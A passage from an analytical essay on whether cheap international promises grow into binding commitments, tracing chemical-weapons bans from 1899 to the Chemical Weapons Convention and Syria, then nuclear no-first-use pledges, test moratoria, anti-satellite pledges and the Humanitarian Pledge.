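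This record shows little, if any, restraint. Germany felt a need to claim that it had complied, which is some sign of a norm. But according to Price and Tannenwald, it also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with guns and howitzers, which amounts to rejecting the reason for the rule.

### How the promise came back

The rule might not have survived the war. Price and Tannenwald trace its revival partly to supporters of gas weapons. Chemical companies in the United States and Britain were seeking tariffs, and the armies' chemical warfare departments were trying to survive peacetime budget cuts, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated the same stories, and the resulting public alarm led to demands for a ban.

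At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and prohibit only its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban anyway. He was ready to settle for less if he met stiff opposition, but he met none. The delegates thought the ban was neither new nor important, because the Hague declaration and the Versailles Treaty had already condemned gas and armies could go on preparing for chemical war. The resulting treaty never came into force because France didn't ratify it, but its gas clause became the basis of the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

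The old signature made the new one easier by making it look like a repetition, which is an odd kind of carry-over. But the new promise demanded almost as little as the old one, so the episode doesn't show that signing undemanding promises leads governments to accept burdensome obligations.

Another 1899 declaration, which makes a rough comparison, prohibited dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. Military aviation barely existed, so governments gave up about as little as they had by promising not to use gas. The declaration ran for only five years, and when governments renewed it in 1907, several great powers stayed out. By 1945 air forces had burned down dozens of cities. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price argues that people grew used to images of civilians killed by bombs but never to images of civilians choking on gas. An early ban that required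 little sacrifice was evidently not enough to create a taboo. The ban on gas, by contrast, had no expiry date, and governments reaffirmed it after they had seen the weapon used.

### From Geneva to a verified ban

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of similar liquids, materials and devices, along with bacteriological weapons. The broader wording closed the loophole that Germany had used at Ypres. But governments could still make and store gas, and nobody was responsible for checking what they did.

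France, the Soviet Union, Britain and dozens of other states then added reservations that narrowed their promise to not using gas first. They would observe the protocol only towards other members, and would no longer be bound if an enemy, or in many cases an enemy's ally, used gas first.

Two critical states, Japan and the United States, stayed out of the Geneva Protocol for decades. Japan signed it in 1925 but ratified it only in 1970. In the US Senate, David Reed complained that the protocol would force American troops to blow up or bayonet "the next savage race" they fought instead of blinding them with gas for an hour. The Senate did not consent to ratification until 1974.

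A 1972 treaty on biological weapons obliged its members to keep negotiating about chemical ones. The talks went slowly until Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and, in March 1988, against the Kurdish town of Halabja, where it killed thousands. In January 1989, representatives of 149 states met in Paris, condemned the use of chemical weapons, reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol and called for a full ban, but did not name Iraq. Some Arab governments wanted to tie chemical disarmament to nuclear disarmament, with Israel in mind. Price and Tannenwald point out that these governments were disputing who could possess which weapons, and that hardly anyone still defended using gas.

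The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so they give up the right to retaliate with them. They cannot attach reservations to the convention's articles. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine. Members must declare their chemical weapons and weapons factories and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, although no government did so for more than 25 years.

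On the legalisation scale of Abbott and colleagues, the four texts score roughly as follows.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | High, but only in wars between members | High, but covers only projectiles | Low |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | High, but often conditional on the enemy's restraint | Moderate | Low |
| Paris declaration, 1989 | Low | Low | Low |
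| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | High | High | High for inspection, moderate for judging breaches |

The last step is much larger than the others, and the earlier texts do little to explain its timing. The Cold War was ending, and the two countries with the largest stocks, the United States and the Soviet Union, had come to regard chemical weapons as a burden. In 1990 they agreed to stop making them and to destroy most of their stocks. Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to dispose of its older chemical munitions, because many were obsolete and some were leaking.

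Price's account is consistent with part of this. If the taboo had kept gas on the margins of military planning since 1925, it also helped make gas easy to give up. That is plausible, but nuclear weapons and accurate conventional weapons also pushed gas to the margins.

The convention also gives the clearest sign of tipping in its history. It needed ratification by 65 states, about a third of the world's total, and reached that number in October 1996. It took effect six months later. The United States and China both ratified in the last week before it did, and Russia joined in November 1997. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a rush at about this point. But governments had a material reason to hurry as well as a wish to belong, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies had lobbied for ratification to protect their exports.

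### Why armies held back in the Second World War

In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany assured one another that they would observe the Geneva Protocol. None of them used gas on a large scale in battle in Europe during the Second World War, although all three had used it in the First. The German government murdered millions of people with gas in its extermination camps, so a general horror of gas does not explain its army's restraint.

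Price and Tannenwald report near-agreement among historians on three reasons gas was not used. Both sides threatened to retaliate, governments and the public disliked gas, and armies were not ready to use it. Other writers add that gas was not very useful.

Records of leaders' discussions suggest that they held back from using gas mainly out of fear and expediency. In the summer of 1940 Britain planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, which would have broken its promise not to use gas first. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They advised against it because gas would slow the Allied advance in France and expose British cities to retaliation. Germany had a nerve agent, tabun, that the Allies lacked. Hitler's advisers didn't know the Allies lacked it,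 and one warned him in 1943 that the enemy probably had it too.

Poor military value also explains much of the restraint in using gas. Masks protect trained soldiers, wind is unreliable, and troops who attack through their own gas have to fight in protective clothing. Price and Tannenwald reply that officers never agreed about this and that armies had often judged gas useful. Yet they also say that gas is easier to defend against than any other recent offensive weapon, which lends some support to the view they dispute.

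Their best point is that the other two causes, lack of preparation and fear of retaliation, need explaining themselves. Armies were unprepared for chemical war partly because politicians and the public had resisted treating gas as a normal weapon, so lack of preparation is not a separate explanation. Bombing cities also invited retaliation, but both sides did it anyway, so something had made them see gas as different.

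The economist Thomas Schelling gave a less moral account of that line in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Enemies who want to limit a war can't negotiate over how much gas is acceptable, or where, but both can recognise "no gas" without discussion. This fits the model of cheap talk. If each side prefers a war without gas to one in which both use it, and neither would gain a lasting advantage by using it first, a promise alone can help them coordinate. The reservations stated the condition on which the arrangement depended, although they look like a weakness. On this reading, the protocol helped prevent gas warfare in Europe even if no decision-maker thought gas immoral.

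### Those who could not reply

Fear of retaliation cannot protect people who have no means of retaliating. Italy had ratified the protocol but sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers from December 1935. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. Iraq, also a party to it, used gas against Iran for most of their 1980–88 war. In all three cases the victims were poorly protected and, at least at first, could not retaliate with chemical weapons.

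Price and Tannenwald explain this pattern differently. The original promise covered only wars between its members, who saw themselves as the civilised states, and the two scholars think this boundary persisted. Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told a questioner, "You are living on a civilized continent." But the states with gas masks and chemical factories were largely the ones that called themselves civilised, so both explanations predict the same victims.

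Separating them requires a case in which a government could have used gas on a helpless enemy and refrained. Price and Tannenwald cite several wars, but some of these examples now look weak. One is Vietnam, where the United States used tear gas on a large scale. Another is France's restraint in Algeria, but the historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented the French army's use of toxic gas against fighters in caves there.

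The Pacific war is their strongest example. Gas would have been highly effective against Japanese soldiers in tunnels and caves, and they see no threat that Japan would have retaliated in kind. But Franklin Roosevelt had declared in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and it kept this promise although it had not ratified the protocol. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would not expect a government to keep an unenforced promise when it stood to gain by breaking it. The example isn't perfect, because Japan could still have retaliated by using more gas against America's ally China, and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, raised the idea of using gas in 1945.

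The norm also changed what governments said about using gas. Germany in 1915 and Senator Reed in the 1920s argued openly that gas was no worse than other weapons. Italy made no such claim when it used gas in Ethiopia. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then said it supported the general rule against it. Price and Tannenwald take this as evidence that the taboo had grown stronger. It probably had, but it did not stop Iraq from gassing Iranians, and the United Nations imposed no sanctions on Iraq for these attacks.

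### Syria

On 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus, killing hundreds of people. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, observed that the attack provoked governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. The United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy.

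Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was reinforcing the norm. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, the outcry was widespread, and a government that had been outside the convention had joined it. This kind of reasoning is risky because if both obeying and violating a norm strengthen it, no event can count as evidence that the norm is weakening.

The next few years did count against it. Syrian forces dropped chlorine on towns and used sarin again in 2017. The United States launched missile strikes in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France, but these did not destroy the programme. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that identified those responsible. OPCW members responded in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself. By January 2026 OPCW investigators had issued five reports naming the perpetrators of seven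 attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. They mostly blamed the government, but also blamed the Islamic State group. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021.

Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some were of the type used at Ghouta, according to a United Nations record of a Security Council briefing. Syria's 2013 declaration had therefore been false, and inspectors had been unable to uncover everything it omitted while Assad was in power.

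In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. In August it confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such step in Syria since 2014. According to Defence24, the bombs were empty, 19 of the 26 known problems with the original declaration remain unresolved, and up to 100 sites may need inspection. Syria's envoy, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

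### Poisonings and tear gas

Governments have also used these agents to kill or try to kill individuals. In 2017 assassins killed Kim Jong Nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, with the nerve agent VX at an airport in Malaysia. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who came into contact with the poison months later, died. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with a similar agent in 2020. The *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* blames Russia for both Novichok attacks and says that Russia "highly likely" killed Navalny with the toxin epibatidine in 2024. Russia denies involvement.

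After Salisbury, more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and in 2019 the OPCW's members added Novichok agents to the convention's list of controlled chemicals. Russia disputed the facts of the Salisbury case but accepted the addition, which tightened the rule, much as Iraq had claimed to support the rule in 1988.

In Ukraine, the main dispute concerns CS, a tear gas that the convention allows police to use but prohibits as a method of warfare. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* describes Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use CS to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them. Such use weakens the old argument that these gases make war more humane.

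The OPCW had previously confirmed CS tear gas at several places in Ukraine without saying who had used it. In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation that concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS grenade on a trench near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, calls this the first investigation to connect the gas with the Russian military. Two OPCW-designated laboratories found CS in the samples. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, Ukraine traced the grenades to a state-owned Russian factory, and the OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met its standards.

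Ukraine's finding in the Illinka case is weaker than a finding by the OPCW itself, because Ukraine is a party to the war and ran the investigation. The OPCW vouched for the chemistry and the procedures but did not assign blame. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, Russia's envoy claimed that the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. He also accused Ukraine of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a far more toxic agent. Italy (2025) told OPCW members that the agents used in Ukraine included chloropicrin, but the laboratory results in the Illinka case concern only CS.

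The Ukrainian government says it has recorded 14,189 attacks with chemical munitions since February 2023, after which 3,664 soldiers sought medical help (UA.News, *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy*, 2026). Even a much lower number would mean that the use of chemical weapons was routine.

The response has been mostly diplomatic. Thirty-four countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. On 24 November Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111. Such exclusion is what Finnemore and Sikkink mean by pressure for conformity and esteem, and Russia evidently wants the seat because it keeps standing. There is no sign that the exclusion has changed what its troops do.

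The organisation is also short of money. TASS reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) that members had not paid about 20 million euros for 2026, a quarter of the organisation's budget, and that its head had asked all departments to pause operational work from 1 December.

### Answers to the five questions

1. *What did governments promise, and at what cost?* In 1899 they gave up a shell that no army possessed. The Geneva Protocol cost a little more, because it ruled out starting a chemical war but allowed governments to prepare for one. The convention was expensive. The United States alone spent tens of billions of dollars on destroying its weapons.

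2. *Who joined, in what order, and were critical states among them?* The United States stayed out of the first promise, and neither it nor Japan had ratified the second when the Second World War began. The largest owners of chemical weapons did join the convention, around the point at which a third of the world's states had ratified. It now has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, and outsiders believe that North Korea has thousands of tonnes of chemical agents.

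3. *Did a forum or monitor keep the promise alive?* For most of a century nobody had that task. A series of conferences revived the promise after it had failed, usually because a war had just shown what gas does. Since 1997 the OPCW has supplied the inspectors and laboratories, and its findings have made denial harder, but it depends on governments for access and money.

4. *Did later steps become costlier and more binding?* Yes, more clearly than in the Helsinki or human rights cases, but it took 98 years to get from the first promise to a verified ban in force. The cheap texts gave negotiators wording and precedents. The costly step came when the two largest owners no longer wanted the weapons.

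5. *Did conduct change, compared with what would have happened anyway?* Members finished destroying all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, in July 2023, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) records. The United States would probably have scrapped much of its share without a treaty, but other countries could not have verified it. On use, the promise failed in 1915, probably helped European armies to coordinate on restraint after 1939, and gave little protection to Ethiopians, Chinese, Iranians or Syrians, who had no gas of their own with which to enforce it.

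## Promises by nuclear-armed states about using and testing weapons

The largest owners of chemical weapons eventually agreed to destroy them, but the nine states with nuclear weapons have not agreed to destroy theirs. Five of the nine accepted a duty to negotiate about disarmament when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and the other four are outside the treaty. Nuclear-armed governments have more readily promised not to use the weapons first, not to use them against countries that have none, never to fight a nuclear war, and to stop test explosions. Most of these promises had no legal force and required little change of conduct at the time.

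### No first use

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and declared the same day that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. It had no missile that could carry one, so it gave up an option it did not yet have. Leonid Brezhnev made the same promise for the Soviet Union in June 1982. He also gave up little, because the Warsaw Pact had more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO and so had less need to use nuclear weapons first. NATO relied on the threat of first use to make up for its smaller armies, and refused to make the same promise.

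Russia dropped the no-first-use pledge in a new military doctrine in November 1993. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the Russian army was in decay, so NATO's old argument for first use now suited Moscow. The pledge had lasted as long as it served Soviet military interests, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. East German files released after reunification recorded exercises in which the Warsaw Pact simulated using nuclear weapons early, so Western governments had been right to doubt the pledge.

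China has kept its no-first-use pledge for more than sixty years, and its forces have mostly been consistent with it. For decades it had at most a few hundred warheads, and Western analysts believe it stored them apart from their missiles, which suits retaliation better than a surprise attack. This gave rivals better evidence of China's intentions than the pledge itself, although a poor country had other reasons to keep its arsenal small. The pledge is now starting to restrict China more, because China is building hundreds of missile silos and will have a force that could do more than retaliate.

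Nobody can verify a no-first-use pledge by inspection, and a government can break it only once, so China's sixty years of compliance are weak evidence of what it would do if it were losing a war over Taiwan. Refusals to make such a pledge are more informative. The Obama administration considered a similar pledge in 2016 and dropped it, partly because allies that rely on American protection objected, so the promise would have had real drawbacks for the United States.

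### Assurances to countries without nuclear weapons

In April 1995 the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT renewed earlier promises not to use nuclear weapons against members that had none. All except China kept an exception for a country that attacks them alongside a nuclear-armed ally. The five renewed these promises days before a conference opened to decide how long the treaty would last. They very much wanted the indefinite extension that the conference approved, and the assurances were a small concession in return.

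Ukraine received the best-known assurances. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, though Moscow kept the means to launch them. In Budapest on 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or nuclear weapons against it. Ukraine joined the NPT, and by June 1996 it had sent the last warheads to Russia. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because a "guarantee" might have obliged the United States to fight.

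In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia largely repeated to Ukraine what they had already accepted in the United Nations Charter and the Helsinki Final Act, so they took on almost no new obligations. Ukraine bore the main burden, because it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory.

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the consultations that the Budapest Memorandum provides for, but Russia did not attend. Russian officials later argued that Russia had promised Ukraine only not to use nuclear weapons against it. Russia has kept that part of the promise so far. Ukraine might not have been safer if it had kept the warheads, since it would have needed years to gain control of them and Washington and Moscow would both have opposed it. But any government asked to give up a weapon in exchange for an assurance can point to Budapest, which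 makes it harder to persuade governments to accept such assurances.

### A nuclear war cannot be won

After their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement may have helped by giving both governments a shared aim to cite, but Kydd credits Gorbachev's later concessions with reassuring the West.

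On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States repeated the sentence in a joint statement. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Within days Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert, and Russian officials later hinted at nuclear use whenever Western governments considered sending Ukraine better weapons.

Russia did not break the statement, because it has not started a nuclear war. The statement is so general that all five governments could sign it whatever they intended, and a government that endorses it can still make nuclear threats. Such threats even depend on the belief that nobody could win a nuclear war, since they frighten only people who hold it.

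### Disarmament promises at the review conferences

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and at two of these conferences the nuclear-armed members made more specific promises. In 2000 they accepted thirteen steps, which included giving an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, bringing a ban on nuclear tests into force soon, and preserving the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002. In 2010 members agreed on 64 actions, many of which repeated the steps of 2000. The table gives the results since then. The reasons for the last three failures come from the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

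| Year | Agreed text on disarmament | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Thirteen steps | |
| 2005 | None | Disputes over the agenda and over whether the steps of 2000 still counted |
| 2010 | Plan of 64 actions | |
| 2015 | None | The United States rejected a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | None | Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant |
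| 2026 | None | Several disputes, chiefly over a paragraph on Iran |

In May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft to the delegates. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

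Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, treats each of the three recent failures as a deadlock over a single regional issue and thinks the conferences should stop focusing on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talk about disarmament. The drafting history supports Chatham House's view. Geo News (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start work on a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their long-range nuclear forces. Even if members had settled the Iran dispute, they would have asked less of those two governments than in 2010, when they encouraged both to make deeper cuts.

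New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left no treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. Governments had repeated their political promises for 25 years while the binding agreements that supported them ended. By then, many states without nuclear weapons had lost patience and written their own treaty banning the weapons.

Nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by Geo News). But the United States and Russia made most of those cuts under treaties with each other or because the Cold War had ended, and many came before the promises of 2000.

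### The nuclear taboo

If the promises restrained states so little, something else must explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains it well where both sides had nuclear weapons. It is less convincing for the wars that nuclear-armed states fought, and sometimes lost, against enemies without them, such as the American war in Vietnam or the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

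Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a norm against using nuclear weapons grew through practice and stigma. The norm hardly existed in August 1945. Stanford News (2017) reports that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Over the next decade, peace campaigners, scientists and non-aligned governments at the United Nations described nuclear weapons as fundamentally different from other weapons, and radioactive fallout from tests seemed to prove them right. Each war that ended without nuclear use then made any future use look more shocking.

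Tannenwald's best evidence comes from people who disliked the norm. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in private that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, because it stopped them from treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon in Korea. Their complaint means that people almost certainly felt the restraint before any government had made a general no-first-use pledge. In her account, later pledges and treaties put an existing norm in writing and helped to fix it.

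The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a "tradition" rather than a taboo. In his view, leaders respect it mainly because they fear for their reputation and do not want to set a precedent. The difference can be tested because, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains, people who hold a taboo should still think an act wrong when its costs and benefits change.

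In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to test the American public's aversion to using nuclear weapons, and found it weak. Respondents became much more willing to use nuclear weapons when told that these would destroy an important target more reliably than conventional ones. Those who still objected mostly worried that other states would follow the example and attack the United States or its allies, which is closer to Paul's tradition of non-use than to a taboo.

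Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave Americans a choice like Harry Truman's in 1945, between a ground invasion of Iran that might kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that could end the war. Sixty per cent approved of the strike even when it would kill two million civilians. In another version, 67 per cent preferred a conventional bombing attack that would kill 100,000, according to CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, so the public also tolerated killing civilians with conventional weapons. Later experiments in the United States and India, which their author describes in Lawfare, found that between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use, even when a foreign country carried out the attack. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and a taboo ought to matter most in such cases.

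These results weaken one part of Tannenwald's account, her argument that leaders held back partly because they expected the public to be appalled. It seems that much of the public would not be, at least at first. The rest of her account is less affected, because it rests on records of what presidents and their advisers said, and they are the people who decide. Survey respondents also answered within minutes, with no pictures of the dead and no generals or allies arguing against the strike. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) goes further, arguing that theoretical flaws in the survey research limit what it can tell us about past and future non-use. That may be so, but a defender of the taboo still has to explain why such large shares of the public would approve of breaking it.

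Pledges hardly appear in either the surveys or the archives. In the experiments, Americans who opposed nuclear use worried about precedent, while the archives show Eisenhower complaining about public feeling.

### Stopping nuclear tests

Governments have had more success in giving up nuclear test explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961. In 1963 the three agreed to test only underground. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992, and both then declared moratoria. Britain also stopped, and France and China followed in 1996 after a final series of tests.

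The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that September. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Clinton signed it with the pen that John F. Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but only 35 of the necessary 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States.

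The moratoria have lasted anyway. Governments had carried out more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature. The national totals in *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) show ten since then: two each by India and Pakistan in 1998, and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. In January 2026, the current period without a nuclear explosion became the longest since 1945.

The testing moratoria are less secure in late 2026 than that record suggests. In October 2025 Donald Trump said that the United States would begin testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both deny it. A week later, according to Lendon, Putin told his military to start preparing for tests. A year on, neither the United States nor Russia had carried one out. Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, reports that Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, urged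 nuclear-armed states in November 2026 to keep strictly to their moratoria. Ulyanov nevertheless thought it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, and repeated that Russia would respond to an American one.

### Why the moratoria lasted

One reason is that testing had become less useful. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715, and American laboratories learned to check ageing warheads with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A worldwide halt also preserves the American lead in test data over China, which has tested 45 times. The United States, at least, gave up little by pledging a moratorium and stood to gain from it.

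This explains China and India less well. China is enlarging its arsenal and could learn a good deal from new tests. India has tested three times, and one of the scientists behind its 1998 tests later claimed that its hydrogen bomb had performed poorly. But another test would have endangered India's 2008 civil nuclear agreement with the United States. Both governments kept an unenforced promise despite having a military reason to break it, though the reason was hardly urgent.

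A test ban is also easier to monitor than a promise about using weapons. Although the treaty is not in force, more than 90 per cent of the 337 planned facilities in its monitoring network are working, and the network detected all six North Korean tests. Very small explosions are harder to detect, so the American accusations are difficult to settle.

Each moratorium depends on the others. Russia said in 2023 that it would not test as long as the United States did not. If every nuclear power prefers no tests to tests by all of them, they are in something like a stag hunt, where a promise can help even if nobody enforces it. This dependence also makes the moratoriums fragile. Robert Floyd, who heads the body preparing for the test-ban treaty, warned in Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* that one major power's test could set off a "domino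 effect", which would be a cascade of the kind Granovetter described, but towards more testing.

The low value of testing is probably the main reason the modern moratoria have lasted. The moratorium of 1958 was just as clear and reciprocal, but it collapsed while weapon designs were still improving quickly and no agreed network existed to detect cheating. The modern moratoria have also been easier to keep than the Budapest assurances, because Russia could gain land by breaking its promise to Ukraine, and no war has yet given a government a comparable reason to test.

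### A comparison from space

The United States tried to start a similar norm in April 2022, when it promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth to destroy satellites. A Russian test five months earlier had created more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris. The United States had already shown in 1985 that it could destroy a satellite. The promise covers only tests, so a government that makes it may still develop such weapons and use them in war, as the Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue* (2025) points out.

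The pledge spread quickly at first. Twelve more countries had made it by April 2023 (*3 more countries pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests*, 2023), and the European Union's remaining members then joined as a group. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to make the pledge. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. These three are the only countries besides the United States that have carried out destructive anti-satellite tests (Sooi, *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, 2023). Opponents said that the resolution was too narrow and that they wanted a binding treaty first.

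By October 2023, 37 states, including the United States, had made the pledge, and by January 2025 there were 38. About 155 governments voted for the norm, but about a quarter as many took the slightly more demanding step of making the promise themselves, and nearly all of those had no such missiles to test. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) reports that Russia and China have their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States rejects as impossible to verify properly.

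### Answers to the five questions

1. *What did governments promise, and at what cost?* China and the Soviet Union gave up a first strike when they had little use for one, and the five powers gave up nothing by repeating Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence. The Budapest assurances were nearly free for the three governments that gave them, while Ukraine handed over its warheads. The moratoria required some sacrifice, more from China and India than from the United States. Ratification seems to have mattered little, since Russia has not tested since withdrawing its own.

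2. *Who joined, in what order, and were critical states among them?* The test-ban treaty went far past one third of the world's states without bringing in the nine it still needs, although most of those have stopped testing. The anti-satellite pledge has one critical state out of four. Few nuclear-armed governments have promised no first use, and those that refuse are mostly the ones that would have to change their plans.

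3. *Did a forum or monitor keep the promise alive?* For testing, yes. The monitoring network began work without waiting for the treaty. The NPT conferences kept disarmament promises on the agenda but could not make anyone keep them, and Russia simply skipped the consultations on Ukraine.

4. *Did later steps become costlier and more binding?* On testing they did, from the partial ban of 1963 to the text of 1996, but the last step never entered into force. On disarmament, governments repeated themselves in 2010 and have agreed on nothing since, while New START and older treaties lapsed.

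5. *Did conduct change, compared with what would have happened anyway?* Tests would have become rarer after the Cold War without any promise. Chinese and Indian restraint is the best evidence that the moratoria added something. There is little sign that pledges explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and the assurances to Ukraine did not protect its borders.

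## The Humanitarian Pledge and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

At the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member, including the five nuclear powers, accepted a sentence expressing "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of using nuclear weapons. The sentence required nothing of them. But governments that had lost patience with the nuclear powers built a campaign on it, which by 2021 had produced a binding treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty.

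### From one country's pledge to a treaty

The campaign began with three conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. Norway held the first in Oslo in March 2013, Mexico the second in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria the third in Vienna that December. Attendance grew from 127 states to 146 and then 158, according to the chairs' summaries in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). All three conferences concluded that no government or relief organisation could cope with the aftermath.

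The delegates in Vienna disagreed about what to do next. Article 36's *Austria pledges to work for ban on nuclear weapons* (2014) counts 44 states that called for a ban. The American delegate said the United States would not support one. The chair's summary could only record both views, so Austria followed it with a one-page pledge, made "solely in her national capacity". In it, Austria called on governments to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" and promised to cooperate with anyone who wanted to do so. The gap was that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons for all their members, but none did so for nuclear weapons.

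In January 2015 Austria sent the text to all UN members and invited them to endorse it. By 18 May, 86 states had done so, and Austria had renamed it the Humanitarian Pledge (Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Austrian document on nuclear abolition supported by 86 nations* (2015)). The total passed 100 within days, as that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference was ending. It eventually reached 127, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The attendance in Oslo was also 127, but the two lists are different.

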